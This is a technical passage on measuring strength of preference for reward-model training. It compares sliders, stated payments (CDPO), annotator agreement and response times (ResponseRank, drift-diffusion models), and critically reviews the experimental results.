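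When a program measures quality, the gaps between rewards contain information. *Smooth Operator* (2026) trains models on spatial reasoning with rewards that depend on how precise an answer is. It multiplies a response's relative standing in the group by the response's actual reward. With 50,000 training examples, this gave 60.0% accuracy, compared with 54.4% for GRPO. Using the actual rewards alone gave 43.1% and unstable gradients, so even accurate magnitudes may need some control.

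Keeping the magnitudes within a group is not enough to deal with a rare, dangerous answer. In the painkiller example, answers A, B, C and D have utilities of 3, 2.9, 2.8 and 0. If a group contains one of each, GRPO pushes C up slightly and D down hard, while GOPO pushes C down a third as hard as D. But if the policy gives D only 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight will not contain it. In those groups, GRPO scales up the reward differences due to wording between A, B and C until they have the same standard deviation as the rewards in a group that includes D.

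*ViRA* avoids this by dividing all advantages in a training batch by the same number. Differences in wording then affect the advantages much less than a dangerous dose does, provided that the reward model's gaps are right. A developer who doesn't trust those gaps could rank responses within each prompt and give more weight to prompts where mistakes are serious, but those weights would have to come from somewhere other than the rankings.

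## From 2021: strength measured by scales, money and response time

A ranking of the answers to one prompt doesn't show how serious a mistake on that prompt would be. To find out, a developer has to ask annotators for more than a ranking, or observe something else about their choices. Since 2021, researchers have tried to measure this with sliders, sums of money and the time people take to decide.

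Sliders came from robotics. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), Nils Wilde and three colleagues showed people two robot movements and had them move a slider towards the better one, further for a stronger preference. They reported that robots learned more effectively from sliders than from plain choices. A slider can record finer differences than labels such as "slightly better", but people may still differ in how they use it. It also has an end, so people may move it equally far to mark down a wrong film date and a dangerous dose of painkiller. In *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024), Li, Zhang and colleagues add that such feedback often complicates the interface and demands more mental effort.

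### Payments for a better answer

Whitfill and Slocum measured strength of preference in money because $5 is worth five times as much as $1, and because annotators are used to thinking in prices. Five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers paid about $15 an hour, labeled more than 25,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For each pair, an annotator picked the better response and stated the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. The annotators said that stating an amount made each label take 6 to 10% longer.

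If $w$ is the stated payment, the loss on a pair is

$$\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)-w\big)^2.$$

Each payment sets a target for the reward gap between two answers, and the loss rises if the gap is too wide or too narrow. If an annotator would pay $10 to get painkiller answer C instead of the dangerous D, and $0.20 to get A instead of B, the first gap should be 50 times the second. Whitfill and Slocum prove that with unlimited payments covering every pair, maximising the fitted reward always selects the developer's preferred model. The proof assumes that the payments are accurate and that an extra dollar is always worth the same to the person paying. Their experiments used cardinal DPO (CDPO), a version of DPO with this loss.

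One proposed adjustment divides each annotator's payments by their standard deviation. This removes differences in wealth and generosity, but it can also remove real differences in importance. If one annotator handled only medical questions and another only birthday poems, their adjusted payments would have the same spread. The adjustment is safe only if all annotators see a similar mix of prompts.

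### Results with real and simulated payments

In the most direct experiment, annotators judged whole models. Each test used two models that gave different answers to only three prompts. Annotators chose the better answer to each prompt, stated their payments, and then said which model they preferred overall. DPO and CDPO used the judgments on the three prompts to weight the two models in a mixture, and a method was correct if it gave more weight to the model the annotator preferred overall. CDPO was correct in 90.3% of 401 tests and DPO in 83.3%.

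Counting wins and using the payments favoured the same model in 88% of tests and different models in the other 48. The published percentages imply that annotators were indifferent in 12 of these, which counted as correct for both methods. They also imply that CDPO, which uses the payments to measure strength of preference, favoured the right model in 32 of the remaining 36.

This is the best evidence in the study, because the target is the annotators' overall judgment rather than the payments. The two may still be linked, since someone who has just priced three improvements can compare the models by adding up the prices. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several designs and expanded this one after it gave promising results, which tends to exaggerate an effect.

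Another experiment used a reward model in place of annotators. CDPO trained on the exact gaps between this model's scores, while DPO trained only on which response scored higher. Judged by reward-model scores, CDPO improved on the starting model 50% more than DPO did, and it had improved more after 2,000 training steps than DPO had after 14,000. Its advantage was largest on pairs with large gaps. People can't report gaps this precisely, so the result is closer to an upper limit on CDPO's advantage with human annotators than a forecast of it.

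The results were less clear when Whitfill and Slocum trained on the real payments. The table shows how often each method favoured the better response on held-out pairs and how often it beat GPT-4 on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs counted equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
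| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard wins | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO did better on substance and worse on style, as expected if the payments directed training towards important differences. But a coin toss would score 50% on the first row, so neither method had learned much about which response was better. The results also depend heavily on $\beta$, which was 0.1 here. The first row becomes 50% for DPO and 65% for CDPO with $\beta=0.01$, and 34% for both with $\beta=0.25$. A score so far below chance suggests a problem with the training or the test. The Arena-Hard scores amount to roughly 30 wins against 19 on the benchmark's 500 prompts, a difference chance could easily produce.

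### Whether stated payments measure strength

The payments were hypothetical, but Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research that found little difference between hypothetical and real payments. If people overstate every payment by the same factor, only the scale of the rewards changes in training. The ratios between gaps would be wrong if people exaggerated more for some kinds of improvement, for instance by naming large sums for safety because that seems responsible. Annotators were also pricing answers to other people's questions, and some answers, such as the safe dose of a drug, are worth little to someone who doesn't take the drug.

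In one check, Whitfill and Slocum tested how well each method's rewards predicted payments on new pairs. CDPO's squared error was 56% lower than DPO's, which they take as a sign that payments contain information missing from plain choices. The result does show that the payments are not pure noise. But only CDPO is trained to predict payments, so it would have an advantage even if annotators simply paid more for longer answers.

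The payments don't follow a logistic distribution, but this is weak evidence against the Bradley-Terry model, which allows any distribution of reward gaps across pairs. If 90% of pairs had a gap of 0.1, the rest had a gap of 5, and every vote followed the Bradley-Terry curve exactly, the gaps would still not follow a logistic distribution. A better test would have many people choose and state payments for the same pairs, then check whether vote shares rise with the average payment as the curve predicts. The training data can't be used for this test because only one annotator judged each pair. On a small shared set, annotators agreed about 67% of the time.

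### Ranking comparisons by strength

In *ResponseRank*, Timo Kaufmann and three colleagues use rougher signals of strength, such as how quickly an annotator chose or how many annotators agreed. Their method relies only on the order of these signals:

1. Sort the comparisons into groups within which the signal should mean the same thing, such as all comparisons by one annotator.
2. Rank the comparisons in each group from the strongest preference to the weakest, for example from the fastest choice to the slowest.
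3. Use the reward model to calculate a gap for each comparison, by subtracting the rejected response's score from the chosen one's.
4. Add an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero at the bottom of the ranking.
5. Fit the ranking with the Plackett-Luce model, treating the comparisons as items and the gaps as their scores.

For gaps $\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_k$, in order from the strongest preference to the weakest, the loss is

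$$\mathcal L=-\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{e^{\Delta_j}}{1+\sum_{i=j}^{k}e^{\Delta_i}}.$$

The 1 in the denominator is the imaginary comparison's term, $e^0$. Ranking every real comparison above it pushes the gaps above zero, so the chosen response gets the higher score. With one comparison in a group, the formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

Suppose an annotator quickly picks painkiller answer C over D and slowly picks A over B, and the reward model gives both comparisons a gap of 1. Bradley-Terry training pushes each gap wider with a force of 0.27. ResponseRank pushes the C-D gap wider with a force of 0.58 and the A-B gap narrower with a force of 0.15.

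A group can include comparisons from different prompts, so the method can learn that the gap between two painkiller answers is larger than the gap between two poems. Ordinary comparisons never show this directly. The loss still uses only the order of the gaps, like an ordered metric scale. For a single group, it keeps falling as the gaps spread further apart in the right order, so the sizes of the learned gaps depend on overlaps between many comparisons and on how the network generalises.

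To measure whether a reward model has learned strength of preference, Kaufmann's team propose the Pearson Distance Correlation (PDC). It correlates the true and predicted utility gaps across many pairs of items, ignoring which item in each pair is better. A value of 1 means the predicted gaps rise in a straight line with the true ones, and 0 means they have no linear relation. For painkiller answers with utilities of 3, 2.9, 2.8 and 0, scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 put every pair in the right order, but the correlation over the six pairs is only 0.49. A model that reversed every preference could still score 1, so PDC has to be used alongside accuracy. It also requires the true utilities, which are available only in simulations.

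### Where ResponseRank helped

The team first simulated choices and response times. Each dataset had 50 training comparisons, divided into five groups with different response speeds. The table shows the average PDC over 100 runs for ordinary Bradley-Terry training and for three versions of ResponseRank.

| Simulated annotators | Bradley-Terry | ResponseRank | ResponseRank, all in one group | ResponseRank, shuffled times |
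|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Bradley-Terry errors | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Drift-diffusion errors | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

ResponseRank also raised accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points. The gain was smallest with drift-diffusion, a decision model that psychologists have tested extensively. Ignoring the differences in speed, or shuffling the times, gave worse results than using no times, so a misleading signal of strength can make results worse.

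The language experiments used data from MultiPref, in which four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs. The team trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on one randomly chosen judgment per pair and tested them on RewardBench 2, a set of comparisons from other sources.

| Signal of strength | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley-Terry) | 52.6% |
| Random numbers | 47.7% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
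| Annotator's grade, "slight" or "clear" | 53.2% |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6% |

Response times were no more useful than random numbers, but agreement let the model match the Bradley-Terry score with about 30% fewer pairs. That figure doesn't account for the four judgments per pair needed to measure agreement. The extra judgments alone don't explain the gain, since using them as target probabilities in a Bradley-Terry loss raised the score by only 0.5 points, which could be chance. But the team did not test whether spending the same budget on single judgments of four times as many pairs would work better. RewardBench 2 tests the order of responses, so it also can't show whether the gaps became more accurate.

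In the control experiments, a simulator's true reward supplied both the preferences and their strengths. Agents trained with ResponseRank earned 5% more reward than those trained with Bradley-Terry when controlling a simulated cheetah, 4% more when merging into traffic and 7% less when controlling a walking figure. With a simulated swimmer, ResponseRank agents averaged 168 against 21 for Bradley-Terry, but with only five runs, the 95% confidence interval extended about 200 either way. These results are too noisy to show that better gaps lead to better behaviour.

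### Why fast choices can mean strong preferences

The drift-diffusion model explains why response time might reveal strength. A person comparing two options gathers evidence, which drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the utility gap $v$ while random noise moves it both ways. The person chooses once the evidence for either option reaches a threshold $a$. The chance of choosing the better option and the average decision time are

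$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2av}},\qquad \mathbb E[T]=\frac{a\tanh(av)}{v}.$$

The first formula is the Bradley-Terry curve, so the model predicts the same votes and also predicts response time. The table shows both predictions for a threshold of 1.

| Utility gap | Share choosing the better option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |
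| 8 | almost 100% | 0.12 |

When nearly everyone agrees, votes no longer show how large the gap between two options is, but decision time keeps falling as the gap grows. Decision time could therefore measure distances that Thurstone's method cannot, such as how far a dangerous answer falls below the rest. If choosing one option counts as 1 and choosing the other as −1, the average choice divided by the average time equals $v/a$. This estimate stays finite even when everyone chooses the same option.

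Li and colleagues use this ratio to find a person's favourite option through a series of questions. They fitted the model to individual participants in three datasets of human choices and response times, then simulated a learner with a limited time budget. In all three datasets, the learner made fewer errors when it used response times as well as choices. Their analysis shows that response times help most when preferences are strong and add little when they are weak.

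*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) extends the approach to neural reward models, whose training data rarely repeats a pair. The method makes rough estimates of the reward and of the expected response time for each pair, then fits the final reward with a loss in which small errors in those estimates largely cancel. On a dataset of AI-generated images, it beat both learning from choices alone and a simpler way of using response times. However, the true rewards came from an existing reward model, and the choices and times came from a drift-diffusion simulation. The experiment therefore shows that the method works if people behave as the drift-diffusion model assumes.

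### Response times from people who disagree

Response times could also help when people have different utilities. In the earlier example based on Gölz and colleagues, every vote ended in a tie even though 2.5% of users badly wanted option $x$. Under the drift-diffusion model, those users would take about 40% as long as the others to decide.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use response times to estimate a group's average preference. They give faster choices more weight. With a threshold of 1, a choice made in 0.25 units of time counts as about 3, one made in 0.5 units as 1, and one made in 1 unit as 0.16. The average of a person's weighted choices equals that person's utility gap, so averaging over a group gives the group's average gap, even if each person is anonymous and chooses only once. This removes the limit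 that Gölz and colleagues proved for votes.

The result requires everyone to have the same threshold, which the method estimates from the response times. Echenique and colleagues tested the method on 13,793 real choices that 98 people made between money now and $10 later. With response times, the estimated trade-off between money and delay differed from the participants' average by an angle of about 4 degrees, compared with 6 or 7 degrees using choices alone. The improvement is consistent but small, and choosing between two sums of money is much simpler than comparing two long answers.

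In a related result, *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that choices alone are not always enough to adapt a reward model to new people from a few examples of their judgments. It also proves that response times solve the problem if decisions follow the drift-diffusion model.

### When response times mislead

Response time includes the time an annotator spends reading the two responses, which may be far longer than the time spent deciding. If one unit of time in the table above is 4 seconds, gaps of 4 and 8 differ by half a second in decision time. If reading time varies by 5 seconds from one judgment to the next, telling these gaps apart reliably would take about 800 judgments of each pair. Li and colleagues found that not knowing the reading time hardly mattered in their datasets, but Sawarni and colleagues warn that reading time may depend on the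 text in language tasks.

This is probably part of why response times failed in MultiPref. Within each annotator's work, response time had a correlation of 0.47 with text length and only −0.08 with agreement, whereas a useful measure of strength would have a strong negative correlation with agreement. The recorded times also included the time spent grading the responses on several criteria and writing justifications. A simpler task that recorded only the choice might give better results.

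Differences in caution also distort the estimates. If two annotators have the same utility gap of 2 but one has a threshold of 1 and the other a threshold of 2, the more careful one takes about twice as long, and the preference appears half as strong. ResponseRank groups by annotator, which avoids comparing response times between people. Grouping doesn't help when one person gets tired or bored, or clicks without reading. Under Echenique and colleagues' weights, a careless click after a fraction of a second would count as a very strong preference.

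The most serious problem is that response time, like the share of votes, depends on how easy a difference is to see. This would be true even if response times were measured perfectly. People notice an obvious spelling error at once but may need a minute to work out that a dose is dangerous, so their response times would make the spelling error look more important than the dangerous dose.

### Choosing a signal

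| Signal | Cost | Main source of error | Comparing people | Comparing prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slider | A harder judgment on each pair | Vague positions and a fixed end | People use the scale differently | The end may stand for gaps of very different sizes |
| Stated payment | 6 to 10% more time | No real money involved | Needs rescaling for each person | One unit for all prompts |
| Agreement | Several judgments per pair | Few judges, so few distinct values | Needs no personal scale, but mixes taste with error | Depends on how visible the difference is |
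| Response time | Almost nothing to record | Reading, distraction and other tasks | Needs grouping or a shared threshold | Depends on length and difficulty |

Payments suit trade-offs between prompts best, because they measure directly how much an improvement matters to people instead of inferring it from how easily people notice it. There is still little evidence that they improve language models. Agreement has the best results on real language data, but those results come from reward-model tests that don't measure how much better one response is than another. Response time is the easiest to collect, and its successes so far come from simulations and simple choices.

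All four signals depend on what the annotator knows. Someone who doesn't realise that answer D gives a dangerous dose may choose it quickly, offer to pay for it, and agree with other annotators who missed the same error.
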